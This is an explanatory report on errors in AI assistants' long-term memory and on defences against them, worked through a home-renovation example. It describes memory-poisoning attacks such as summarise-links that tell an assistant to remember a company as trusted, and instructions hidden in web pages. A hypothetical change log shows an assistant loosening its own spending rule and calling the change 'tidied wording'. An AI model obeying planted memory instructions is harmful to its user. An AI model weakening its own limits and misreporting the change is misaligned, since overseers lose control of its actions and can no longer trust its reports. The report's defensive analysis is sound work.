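Even so, the check rejected 42% of the true entries on LoCoMo. Zhang and Li attribute this to facts that people state only indirectly or over several messages, because the check requires explicit support. For example, the owner might mention in one chat that her baby is due in March, and in another that she wants to be home before the birth. A strict check might then discard the entry "The work has to finish by March," even though it is sound.

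Repeating the question helped little. On the invented texts, with a less strict cut-off, the share of false entries was 6.9% with one rating and 5.6% with ten. A model that misreads the source once will often misread it again. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the entry with its source, which is sensible even with a single rating.

Zhang and Li recommend the method mainly for entries taken from documents and tool results. For example, an invoice that lists tiles at $1,150 is a clear source for an entry about their price. Five ratings took less than 0.4 seconds in Zhang and Li's tests. They warn that users may treat an entry as a verified fact once it has passed, even though the source itself could be wrong.

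### Agreement with the existing record

Software could instead compare a new entry with what the record already contains. Chen and colleagues added such a rule to their experiment with append-only stores, admitting a new answer only if it matched the majority of the existing entries. When the stores started out mostly true, the rule either helped or made no difference for each of the five models. When they started out mostly false, it made the results worse for all five, and the stores ended up 99.3% false on average, although the models had differed a good deal without the rule.

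The rule rejects corrections when the record most needs them. If the owner says in week eight that she has $60,000, the rule would reject her correction because the three entries based on the wrong sum outnumber it. It would also reject her new limit of $75,000 after the loan, because the limit has just changed and no existing entry agrees with it.

Each of the five models had only three runs, but the results pointed in the same direction for all five. Chen and colleagues don't claim that richer admission rules would fail in this way. A conflict with the record is still a good reason to ask the owner which figure is right.

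### What a source label can add

A label on each entry might help the assistant decide which to believe, but Chen and colleagues found that labels had an effect only when they corresponded to whether the entries were true. Labelling the source did no harm in mostly true stores, but in mostly false ones it didn't reliably reduce either the models' copying of false entries or the number of stores that ended up mostly false. In that experiment, an answer written by the model could easily be either true or false, so knowing that the model had written it was little help.

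In the renovation, the label "written by the assistant" would appear on both the wrong budget and a correct note about the tile delivery, so it would not distinguish them. "Stated by the owner" is much more informative on an entry about her budget, because she knows what she can spend. A contractor's email is good evidence of when he is free, but not of what she has agreed to pay. A useful label therefore has to identify a source that is reliable on the entry's subject.

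The label also has to reflect Wang and colleagues' distinction between supporting a claim and merely influencing it. The $70,000 entry came from the owner's message, but her message doesn't support it. Labelling the entry "stated by the owner" would make the mistake more convincing. "Calculated by the assistant from the owner's message" would be accurate and could prompt the software to check the sum.

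Software can also sort entries by what they are for. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) built MemGuard (not the web-agent system of the same name), which stores and searches facts, past events and instructions separately. That could stop an assistant from treating the event "recommended the premium kitchen" as evidence of what the owner can spend. Chen and colleagues expect such a separation to help because it changes which entries a new one is compared with. But it depends on sorting entries correctly, and GPT-4.1 mini agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 entries. The wrong total would also still be stored as a fact, because it looks like one.

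### Is the entry worth keeping?

Many admission rules are designed to keep a record small and useful, which is a different aim from keeping it true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe A-MAC, which scores a proposed entry *m* on five factors:

$$S(m) = w_1U + w_2C + w_3N + w_4R + w_5T$$

U is how useful the entry is likely to be, C how well the conversation supports it, N how much it differs from existing entries, R how recent it is, and T how long that type of information usually stays relevant. The weights *w* come from examples with known right answers. The software stores the entry if the total passes a threshold.

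On 225 proposed entries, A-MAC admitted 97.2% of those that the answer key marked for keeping, but only 41.7% of the entries it admitted were marked for keeping. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.583, compared with 0.541 for the best earlier system. Considering the type of information, such as a preference, which usually outlasts a passing mood, helped far more than checking whether the conversation supported the entry. Removing the type of information lowered the score by 0.107, while removing support from the conversation lowered it by only 0.015.

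That small contribution doesn't mean that evidence is unimportant, because the test rewarded a system for choosing entries worth keeping and had no planted false entries like those Zhang and Li used. A-MAC also measures support by counting the words that an entry shares, in the same order, with a passage in the conversation. Suppose the owner writes, "My total budget is $60,000." The false entry "Her total budget is $70,000" shares three of its five words with her message. The true entry "She can spend sixty thousand dollars" shares none, so it scores lower.

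The factor for new information has a similar problem. Embeddings barely distinguish the two budget figures, so the owner's correction would look like a near-duplicate of the mistake and earn few points for novelty. A-MAC checks for conflicts between similar entries, but it resolves them in favour of the higher-scoring entry, which may not be the true one.

### What each mistake costs the owner

Suppose the premium kitchen costs $8,000 more than the standard one, and the owner would choose the standard one if the assistant had her budget right. If the check admits the false entry "$70,000" in week two, she may spend the extra $8,000. If it discards a correct entry of $60,000, the assistant has to ask her again in week six, which takes perhaps $10 worth of her time.

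Let *p* be the chance that a proposed entry is false. Discarding it is the cheaper choice on average when

$$p > \frac{\text{cost of losing a true entry}}{\text{cost of losing a true entry} + \text{cost of storing a false one}}$$

For the budget this is 10/8,010, or about 0.1%, so even slight doubt about the total is enough reason to leave it out and ask.

For the gas pipe behind the north wall, the costs are reversed. A false note might cause an unnecessary $200 inspection, while losing a true one could cause $20,000 of damage, or worse. The same formula gives a cut-off of 20,000/20,200, or about 99%, so the assistant should keep the note even if it is probably wrong. A single cut-off for every entry, such as ConsistencyGate's 0.7, can't suit both cases.

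The $10 figure also depends on the assistant noticing the gap and asking. Liu and Zhao tested the effect of both errors by giving models a correct entry, a distorted one or none. Distorted entries raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions that the distortion affected. Missing entries raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that only the entry could answer. The second increase is larger, but its failures include replies that the record doesn't contain the answer. Such a reply is much better for the owner than a confident wrong figure, because the assistant can follow it with a question.

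Discarding a true entry does more harm once the record contains a false one. If the check rejects her correction in week seven, the $70,000 figure stays in the record and she still risks the $8,000. The check therefore shouldn't simply discard a proposed entry that contradicts an important old one.

If nobody can ask the owner about an entry straight away, the software can store her exact words, mark the total as unconfirmed, and leave the question for the next session, rather than storing the entry as fact or throwing it away.

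## Can entries be checked when they are used, and repaired later?

A read-time check tests a stored entry when the assistant is about to rely on it. Marking the budget as unconfirmed, for example, helps only if the assistant looks for confirmation before it recommends a kitchen. Even an entry that was true when the software stored it may be out of date by the time the assistant uses it.

### How GitHub Copilot checks an entry

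GitHub Copilot is a family of AI assistants for programmers. In January 2026, GitHub released a memory feature for it as a public preview for paying customers. The assistants take notes on a repository (the files that make up a software project), and each can use the others' notes.

GitHub's engineers worried more about whether a note would still be true than about finding the right one. Developers keep rewriting code, and they may abandon a change they tried on a separate branch. The engineers considered a background process to merge duplicates, settle conflicts and clear out old notes. They judged it complicated and expensive, and the assistant would still have had to check each note against the code it was working on. Instead, each note carries citations to the lines of code that support it.

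In GitHub's example, an experienced developer proposes a change that sets a version number to v2.1.4 in three files. Copilot's code reviewer concludes that the numbers have to match and stores this entry:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Keeping the version number the same everywhere |
| Fact | The number must match in the client software, the server and the documentation |
| Citations | Line 12 of a client file, line 8 of a server file and line 37 of a documentation page |
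| Reason | If the numbers differ, the connection between programs can fail or develop subtle bugs |

Later, a less experienced developer changes the number in only one file. The reviewer has the entry in its context window, points out the omission and suggests the other two edits. Such an entry goes through these steps:

1. **Load.** At the start of a session, the software puts the repository's most recent entries into the context window.
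2. **Check.** Before the agent applies an entry, the software prompts it to open the cited lines.
3. **Correct or renew.** If the code contradicts the entry or the lines don't exist, the agent should store a corrected version. If the lines support the entry and it is useful, the agent should store it again with a new date.
4. **Expire.** The software deletes an entry after 28 days without use. According to GitHub's documentation, a successful check and use may restart the clock.

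The check requires more judgement than this list suggests. Once the less experienced developer has changed one number, the three cited lines no longer agree, and the reviewer has to decide whether the rule is out of date or the new change breaks it. If it wrongly decides the rule is out of date, it will "correct" a true entry to fit the mistake. The stored reason helps because the lines alone show only that three numbers were the same, which could have been a coincidence.

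According to its documentation, Copilot uses only validated facts about a repository. But its engineers describe a prompt that tells the model to check those facts, so the check depends on the model following the instruction. Ordinary software could at least open the cited lines and load them beside the entry.

With this routine, the renovation assistant would have opened the owner's message in week six and seen "$60,000 in all" next to its own figure of $70,000. The same model could still have repeated the wrong sum, but it would have had a second chance to correct it.

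### GitHub's own tests

To test the check, the engineers planted entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. They report that agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries "across all test cases", but the post doesn't give the number of cases. These entries were fairly easy to catch, since a citation to a missing line fails immediately. An entry that cites relevant lines but slightly overstates what they show is harder to catch. The open models that Liu and Zhao tested for checking entries at the time of writing let through at least 59% of unsupported ones.

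GitHub then compared developers with and without the memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. Feedback on the code reviewer's comments was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without it. If memory made no difference, gaps this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

The company was measuring its own product, and a merged change isn't necessarily correct. The comparison also covers the whole memory feature, so it can't separate the effect of checking entries from the effect of having them. Separating the two would require a third group whose agents used the same entries without opening the citations.

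GitHub's test on past code comes a little closer, because it deliberately included too many notes from abandoned branches. Memory still raised the reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that were right) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%.

### What could a personal fact cite?

Code is a nearly ideal source for this kind of check. An entry can cite an exact line, which takes almost no time to open and is the thing the entry describes. By contrast, the owner's message from week two is only evidence about her budget, and her budget can change while the message stays the same.

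| Entry | Possible citation | What opening it can confirm | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants an oak floor if the price allows | Her original message | Her words, including the condition | She may have changed her mind |
| The electrician has a licence | The public register | Whether the licence is valid today | The register may be slightly behind |
| The surveyor found serious damp | The page of his report | What he found on the day | The wall may have changed since |
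| The electrician is reliable | The log of his visits and invoices | Whether he came on time and kept to his quotes | The visits may be too few to judge |

A past conversation is the easiest of these to cite. Checking an entry against it can reveal that the assistant misremembered what the owner said, but not that she has since changed her mind, so the assistant should also search for anything newer she has said on the subject.

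GitHub stores users' preferences with citations that may include the person's own words, and Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. This is a much weaker check than opening a line of code. In the STALE tests, even the best model usually went along with questions that assumed an outdated fact.

No single source can settle a judgement such as "the electrician is reliable". Whoever reads the log has to make the judgement again, which is slow but might reveal that the original was based on only two visits.

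The 28-day limit also suits code better than personal facts. If Copilot deletes a true entry about version numbers, an agent can work the rule out again from the files. But if the renovation assistant deleted its note about the gas pipe after a month without use, it could recover the fact only from an old conversation, if one still existed. And expiry does not remove a false entry that the agent keeps using and renewing.

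### Keeping the result of a check

Copilot checks an entry each time before using it. MemGuard, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026 for web and coding agents, stores the result of a check with the entry and relies on that result in later uses.

After each task, a language model acting as verifier considers four questions: whether the agent finished the task, whether the evidence fits, whether the steps were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. It scores each from 1 to 5, and the software uses the probability the model gives to every possible score. Suppose the model puts 10% on a 3, 60% on a 4 and 30% on a 5, which the software converts to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The expected score is

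$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.80$$

The software averages the scores for the four questions. If the average is borderline or the scores disagree, the verifier reviews the attempt twice more, once focusing on the evidence and once on the risks. A lesson becomes active only if its average is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence measure is at least 0.60. Otherwise the software rejects it, keeps it as provisional, or stores it as a warning against repeating a mistake.

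The software stores the score, confidence, verdict and date of the check with the lesson. When the agent searches its memory, lessons with good scores and a history of successful use rank higher, while old or disputed ones rank lower. If two lessons about similar situations recommend different actions, the software uses the stored results to choose between them. It also archives stale and low-scoring lessons to keep the active memory within a fixed size.

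MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of four models and four tests. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-Plus, the model with the largest single gain:

| Test | No memory | ReasoningBank | Check once, don't reuse the result | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 60.8% | 64.6% | 64.8% | 67.4% |
| Software repairs | 76.6% | 80.1% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 44.2% | 50.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
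| Single steps on websites (Mind2Web) | 42.3% | 46.2% | 50.0% | 51.8% |

Across all the combinations, MemGuard outscored ReasoningBank, the strongest earlier memory system in the comparison, by 2.4 to 7.9 points. It outscored the version that checked lessons only once by 1.1 to 6.4 points, so managing the lessons after the first check also helped. Some of that gain probably came from merging duplicates and archiving old lessons. The ranking helped too, since Qwen's score on WebArena fell from 58.4% to 50.1% when Wang and colleagues replaced it with a plain similarity search.

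A lesson also keeps its verdict when that verdict is wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 800 of the verifier's decisions and agreed with 86% of those made using one Qwen model and 83% of those made using another. In one analysis, the later steps kept 38 of 60 wrongly accepted lessons from becoming active, leaving 22.

Reusing a verdict takes little compute, but the verdict is based on the evidence available at the time of the check. If a developer changed a file this morning, Copilot's check could detect the change, while a MemGuard score from last month would not reflect it. The tests also covered only coding and web tasks, where visible errors and confirmations help the verifier. It has less evidence to use when an entry concerns the owner's taste in tiles.

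The best-known memory systems did not fully support such checks. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey by a different team, Wang and colleagues, rated seven systems from 2023 to 2025. All seven offered at least partial support for tracing what the assistant wrote and retrieved, but none fully supported handling conflicts or checking entries against evidence. Only the security tools Fides and NeuroTaint, which track how untrusted information affects an agent during a run, fully supported both. Neither tool keeps its findings with the entry for later sessions. Wang and colleagues made the ratings themselves, with no independent second rater, and the seven systems predate both Copilot's memory and MemGuard.

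### When to spend a limited number of checks

Some checks need a person. The owner might put up with ten questions about the record's accuracy, but probably not a hundred, so the assistant should choose carefully when to ask.

In an append-only store, adding a true entry lowers the false share more when the store is small. If 90% of entries are false, one verified entry would lower that share to 82% in a store of 10 (9/11), but only to 89% in a store of 150 (135/151). Fifteen verified entries would lower it to 36% in the small store (9/25) and 82% in the large one (135/165).

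Chen and colleagues tested the effect of timing in stores that started out 90% false. At 15 of the 150 steps, the software stored the truth in place of the model's answer. It did this at the first 15 steps, at even intervals, or at the last 15. They repeated the experiment with 5 and 45 verified entries. The table shows the share of runs that ended in capture, meaning that more than half the entries were false:

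| Verified entries | Early | Evenly spaced | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

The capture rate was 47% with no verified entries. Five early entries cut it by more than half, but 45 late entries did not change it.

Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so 20% means three runs and 47% means seven. The 15 early entries lowered the capture rate by 27 points, short of the 33-point minimum that Chen and colleagues had set in advance. The capture rate without verified entries also seems to have been low by chance, because 79% of the 220 runs with the same set-up in the larger experiment ended in capture. The order of the three schedules is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them, since it held when they ran each schedule 220 times.

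For the renovation, "early" means soon after a topic first comes up. Asking about the total in week two, before the assistant has written anything that relies on it, is more useful than asking in week ten. But no check in week two could have predicted the loan, so the assistant should save some questions for when it sees signs of change or when a purchase would be hard to reverse. A late check is also more useful than the table suggests if the record allows edits, because the assistant can replace the false entries instead of trying to outnumber them.

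### Repairs that cause new errors

Background consolidation, such as ChatGPT's dreaming, could replace false entries, but every rewrite is also a new chance to make a mistake.

*TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes updates that omit important information, corrupt valid entries or add unsupported claims. In one example, an update placed Voltaire in the 17th century although its source connected him with the 18th. Another added an unsupported statement about a man named John W. Ingram.

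To reduce errors in updates, Yang and colleagues use a language model to check each update against the new information and the entries it affects. The model judges whether the update kept the important points, left valid entries intact and added only supported claims. They then trained an agent to prefer updates that scored well. Compared with the best earlier system for each type of error, theirs made 40% fewer omissions, 79% fewer corruptions and 50% fewer unsupported additions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

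This check counts a claim in the old record as support for a new one, even if the old claim is wrong. An update that added "the premium kitchen fits the budget" could pass because the record already put the budget at $70,000. The check can protect a good record from damage, but the software needs the raw log to find a mistake already in the record.

Consolidation can also produce bad notes from correct material. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory in at least one of ten runs. The model went through the puzzles with their correct solutions, repeatedly updating a set of written lessons, and then tried the same puzzles again:

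| Lessons in memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that the model had solved without memory, which favors the first row. But that choice can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first pass and the tenth.

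They also let four newer models manage their own notes for 400 steps, with full freedom to revise and delete:

| Model | No notes | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring a decline from the highest point in a fluctuating series exaggerates it. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also ended ten points below the scores they got without notes, while Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from keeping notes.

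Zhang and colleagues found that the models grouped dissimilar tasks together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as the renovation notes dropped "if the price allows". The choice of model also matters. When the smaller GPT-5-nano took over notes that GPT-5.4 had written about household tasks, the notes became less useful to all three models that used them.

Agents that could choose between keeping raw accounts and consolidating them into lessons mostly kept the raw accounts. These agents were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time, and agents that couldn't consolidate at all did equally well. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw accounts and consolidating only when there is a reason to, instead of after every interaction, though they accept that raw accounts can't all be kept forever.

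### Deletion and rollback

If a false entry gets past every check, someone has to remove it. Wang and colleagues point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that deleting the entry doesn't undo its effects, because the assistant may already have acted on it and learned from the result.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the whole record. It is quick and doesn't require anyone to know which entries depend on which, but it discards everything the assistant has learned since that version. If the owner noticed the wrong budget only in week ten, a rollback to week two would remove the error along with the loan and eight weeks of quotes and appointments.

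A more selective repair keeps the sound entries and flags only those that rely on the mistake. According to Wang and colleagues in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, this requires a history of where each entry came from and where the assistant used it. In the renovation, someone could then trace the $70,000 to the kitchen recommendation and then to the note about premium finishes. They might still miss the cheaper tile samples that the assistant never showed the owner, because nothing in the record would mention them.

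Neither method undoes what has happened outside the record. If the owner has already ordered the premium kitchen, she has to call the supplier herself, so a useful repair would also give her a list of decisions to reconsider.

There is little evidence on how well rollback works for assistants. Wang and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses of MemGuard but didn't test it. A developer could test rollback by planting a wrong budget in a copy of a record and letting the assistant work for several simulated weeks. The developer could then repair the record, ask about the kitchen, the tiles and the floor, and count how many answers still assume the wrong figure.

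## Who should be able to write, inspect and correct the record?

Memory poisoning is the deliberate placing of misleading entries in an assistant's record by someone else, as when a tile shop gets a flattering entry about itself into the owner's real record. A developer who plants a wrong budget in a copy of the record is running a test.

The shop doesn't need access to her account. Her assistant reads web pages, emails and documents, and its software can't always distinguish her instructions from text that other people wrote. An instruction hidden in a page may lead the assistant to store an entry. People who share a record can also mislead the assistant without hidden instructions, like the contractor who writes that the owner has agreed to spend more.

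The effect outlasts the session because the software loads the entry again later, when the page that caused it is no longer present. If the assistant summarises the shop's page in week four and the owner asks for tile suggestions in week ten, the software writes the entry in the first session and reads it in the second, and both operations are ordinary. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that neither session shows both steps, so a check of one session at a time will miss the connection.

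### Companies already try this

Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary companies were planting recommendations for themselves in AI assistants' memory. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. A typical link sat behind a button that offered to summarise a page. Clicking it opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in, asking it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Freely available tools add such buttons to a website, so a shop owner with little technical skill could use one.

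These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many succeeded. It says only that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer worked. Microsoft also sells software that searches for such links. Still, the finding shows that businesses, as well as criminals, want to influence an assistant's record.

A link of this kind puts the company's text in the box where the user types, so the software may treat it as her own message. The link can therefore get around a sensible rule that only the user's own messages can create instructions. To prevent this, the software would have to track whether she typed the words or a link supplied them, and ask her before storing anything from a link.

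### Comparing entries to find a planted one

A planted entry can look harmless by itself. "The shop on Mill Road is reliable" could easily have come from the owner. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, cite a test in which detectors that used language models missed 66% of planted entries. Their own defence compares entries with each other when the assistant is about to use them:

1. The software retrieves several entries related to the request, four in most of the tests.
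2. The model reasons from each entry separately.
3. The software compares the lines of reasoning and drops any entry whose reasoning departs too far from the others.
4. It stores the rejected reasoning in a second memory of "lessons". Before the assistant acts, the software compares the plan with these lessons and has the assistant revise the plan if it resembles one.

If the record had four entries about tiles, three might lead the assistant to compare prices, while the planted one would lead it straight to Mill Road. The software would then drop the planted entry.

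Wei and colleagues tested this on an agent that answers questions about health records, using GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, each with two search methods. The attack succeeded every time without a defence, and between 6% and 36% of the time with A-MemGuard. A model that audited each entry separately left the success rate at 100% in three of the four set-ups and lowered it to 72% in the other. The cut of over 95% claimed in the abstract matches the results at the retrieval stage, not the attack's final success rate. The defence was much weaker on a test of general knowledge, where in one set-up it lowered the attack's success rate only from 48% to 43%.

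The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary health-record questions by about 10 to 12 points in two set-ups, but hardly changed it in the other two.

Its main limitation is that it assumes most entries are honest. In one set-up, the attack succeeded 42% of the time when the software compared two entries and 4% when it compared eight. The method therefore needs plenty of honest entries on the same subject, but a home renovation may produce only one note about tile shops. If most entries on a subject are false, the true one becomes the outlier, which is the weakness Chen and colleagues found in their majority rule. An honest but unusual entry, such as the owner's wish to buy only from her cousin's shop, might also look like an attack.

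### Limiting who can write what

Access rules can stop some of these entries earlier or limit how far they spread. One such rule is to keep separate stores for each user and project. ChatGPT offers a project-only memory, which lets chats in a project draw on each other but shares nothing between them and chats outside it. If the owner also uses the assistant at her job, separate stores keep a planted entry about tiles out of her work chats. But they also keep useful facts from being shared. Her baby's due date affects both the builders' schedule and her handover at the office, so she would have to mention it twice.

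Another rule is to base write permission on roles that already exist. A software project already defines who may change the code and who may only read it, and the same permissions can decide who may store facts about the project. In the renovation, the owner already decides who may spend her money. The electrician could record the dates of his visits but not her budget. Removing him from the project would also end his access to the record, so nobody would have to update a second list of permissions.

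Roles aren't enough on their own, because the assistant usually works with the owner's permissions. When it stores something from a shop's website, the software treats the write as authorised. The software therefore also has to check where the content came from and separate instructions from observations. The assistant can store the observation "The shop's website says it has the lowest prices" along with its source. But "Recommend this shop first" is an instruction, and the software should refuse to store it unless the owner confirms it.

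Ding and colleagues propose five properties that a record should preserve as its contents change, including that an entry shouldn't gain authority or widen in scope. Consolidation can easily give an entry more authority. For example, if a background process shortens "an advertiser says the shop has the lowest prices" to "the shop has the lowest prices", the advertiser's claim becomes the assistant's own belief.

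For the renovation, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the record | Who may add to it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules, such as the $1,000 limit | The owner | The owner |
| Facts about the owner | The owner, or the assistant with her exact words attached | The owner, or the assistant with her approval |
| Observations from pages, emails and contractors | The assistant, with the source attached | The owner or the assistant |
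| History of changes | The software, automatically | Nobody, except that the owner can erase private details |

As with the block on large payments, the software has to enforce the table. Otherwise, persuasive text on a web page might lead the model to ignore it.

### What users can see and change

The owner can check the results only if the product lets her see them. Most of the main assistants offer some way to do this, though the view and the controls differ:

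| Product | What the user can see | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary of what it remembers, and sources below some answers | Correct or delete remembered details, or ask it not to mention a subject |
| Claude app | Short files sorted by topic | Edit the entries |
| Gemini | The accounts she has connected | Choose which accounts to connect, and import memories from another assistant |
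| GitHub Copilot | Her own preferences, and the shared facts of repositories she owns | Delete entries, or switch the memory off for a repository she owns |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A list of saved memories | Delete entries, or switch the feature off |

ChatGPT's summary page is easy to read but incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources the page doesn't display individually. The sources listed under an answer may also not include everything that shaped the answer.

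In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes references to a subject less frequent but leaves the original chat, file or email in place. To remove a fact completely, the owner would have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and every other copy in her summary, files and connected apps. Otherwise, ChatGPT could reuse a wrong budget from an old chat.

Google added the import tool to Gemini in March 2026. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes the company's demonstration, in which a user pastes in a summary of what another assistant remembers and adds it with one click. Gaertner objects that nobody wrote this text, because software assembled it from passing remarks over months of chats. Importing it does give the user a natural moment to read the whole text. But if she pastes in only the summary, the new assistant won't have the original chats to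 check it against. For example, it would receive "Total budget: $70,000" without the message containing "$60,000 in all".

Some entries in GitHub's memory are personal, while others reach everyone who uses the feature on the same repository. Since May 2026, the prompt that asks permission to store an entry has also shown whether it will be visible only to the user or to all contributors to the repository (GitHub, 2026). Someone who approves "use short commit messages" as a personal preference might not want to apply it to twenty colleagues. For company accounts, administrators decide whether the memory is available, and GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) states that the policy is off by default. A permission prompt only helps if people read it, and the owner's approvals within minutes suggest how quickly approving can become routine.

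In some places, users also have a legal right to have errors corrected. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) points out that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate and gives people this right. California's privacy law also provides a right to correct, and it counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. An assistant's guess that the owner is "comfortable with premium finishes" could therefore fall under the law as much as her own words do, though she has to find the error before she can ask anyone to correct it.

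### What a dated history adds

A page that displays only the current entries can't tell her what has changed. Version history is a dated list of changes that records the old text, the new text, and who or what made the change. In week eight, the history of the assistant's identity file might contain this:

```
Week 8, Tuesday
Changed by: assistant, while arranging the tile delivery
Reason given: tidied wording

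- Rule: ask before committing the owner to anything above $1,000
+ Rule: ask before committing the owner to new purchases above $1,000
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. The new rule no longer covers extending the scaffolding contract, cancelling the kitchen for a fee, or ordering more of the same tiles. The two versions sound alike, though, and someone who read only the current file would probably find the new rule reasonable. A reviewer should also worry that the assistant loosened a rule that limits its own conduct, did so during a job the rule applied to, and described the change as a matter of wording.

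With the history, the owner can restore the old line and look up any bookings the assistant made under the weaker one.

An edit history can mislead readers about where a change came from. If text on a supplier's page prompted the assistant to make an edit, the history would still list the assistant as the author. The history is more useful if it also records what the assistant was reading at the time, because somebody can then trace several odd entries back to the same page.

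The assistant must also be unable to rewrite the history. One technique is to store each change with a short code calculated from that change and the previous code. Altering an old change then causes a mismatch with the later codes, which will show as long as a trusted copy of the latest code is kept elsewhere. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues found that the systems they reviewed seldom reported records with this kind of protection.

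The power to restore an old version also needs limits, because restoring last month's record could bring back a planted entry that the owner has since deleted. Ding and colleagues list this power among the new points of attack.

Consumer products offer little of this. OpenAI says version history may be available for saved memories, depending on the user's plan and platform. In a post on the company's forum, *Memory Summary cannot replace Saved Memories for creative work*, a user who keeps details of characters and invented worlds in ChatGPT asks for version history, backups, and fixed entries that the software won't merge or summarise. This is one person's request, but a novelist who wants a character's details to stay the same has much the same problem as the owner with her $1,000 rule.

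### Do people check these records?

All these controls depend on somebody reading the assistant's record. There seems to be no good study of how often people open it, how often they correct it, or what share of false entries they catch. The closest evidence is a 2024 privacy study, *Ghost of the past*, in which 30 of 40 users missed the notice that the software had added a memory. The entries appeared on a page with nothing highlighted, and no participant spotted the private details in them without prompting. All 40 said they wanted more control.

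The owner might read past a private detail, such as her own address, without concern but stop at a false one, such as a budget that is $10,000 too high. The interfaces have also changed since 2024. But someone who misses the notice that an entry exists has no particular reason to check it.

Users explicitly request very few of the entries in their record. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people and found that 96% followed no explicit request. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some indirect ones. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 95%, among 7,051 updates.

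Most of those entries seem sound, since Dash and colleagues judged 84% of them to be directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16% aren't necessarily false, but they are the ones a reviewer would most want to see. Only 65 of the 80 people had any entries. Those 65 averaged about 32 each, of which about five would lack direct grounding. Anyone could read that many short entries in a few minutes.

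Review gets much harder as the record grows. If the renovation assistant stored five entries a day, it would have 420 after twelve weeks:

| Task | Assumption | Time or number |
|---|---|---|
| Read every entry | 10 seconds each | 70 minutes |
| Check every entry against its source | 1 minute each | 7 hours |
| Compare every entry with every other | 420 × 419 / 2 | About 88,000 pairs |

The owner might do the first of these once. Checking a random sample would take less time but could easily miss the entry that matters. If 2% of the entries were false, a sample of 50 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64), but only a 12% chance of including a particular one, such as the wrong budget.

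The owner would do better to review the entries that could harm her most: standing rules, amounts of money, and anything from outside sources. After that, a weekly list of changes would keep the work manageable, since she would read the 35 new entries instead of all 420. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), which evaluated an AI companion, recommends showing users their own statements separately from the system's interpretations. She could then skim her own statements and spend her time on the assistant's conclusions.

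Some errors don't appear in the record. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) interviewed people who use AI companions for conversation and role-play. In one story, a companion broke off a life-or-death conflict to comfort the user over a remembered fear of thunder. The fear may well have been real, and anyone checking the entry would have approved it. The user noticed the problem because the companion's behaviour was absurd. People may catch errors more easily from a visibly wrong answer than by checking the record, but an answer based on a false budget can look sensible.

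### What a readable record leaves out

An owner who reads every entry and finds no errors still can't rule out other influences on the assistant. The software may have loaded an old chat or a connected email, and the model's training affects every answer without appearing in any file.

An accurate list of sources may not show why an assistant recommended something. Wang and colleagues explain that two different runs of an agent can have the same supporting evidence, so the evidence alone can't show what happened in either run. The assistant might recommend the Mill Road shop and cite its price list because a planted entry caused it to look at that shop first and stop there. The price list would be correct, but the owner would never learn about two cheaper shops.

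People can also trust a record too much because they can see it. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research in which people rated chatbots with memory more highly when they could see the memory. The higher ratings are reasonable if the display is accurate and complete, but a tidy summary that leaves out an important entry might have the same effect.

A complete record would include every search, every entry loaded and every tool result, which is far more than the owner would read. Short notes that link to a full log, as in TierMem, would let her look further when something seems wrong.

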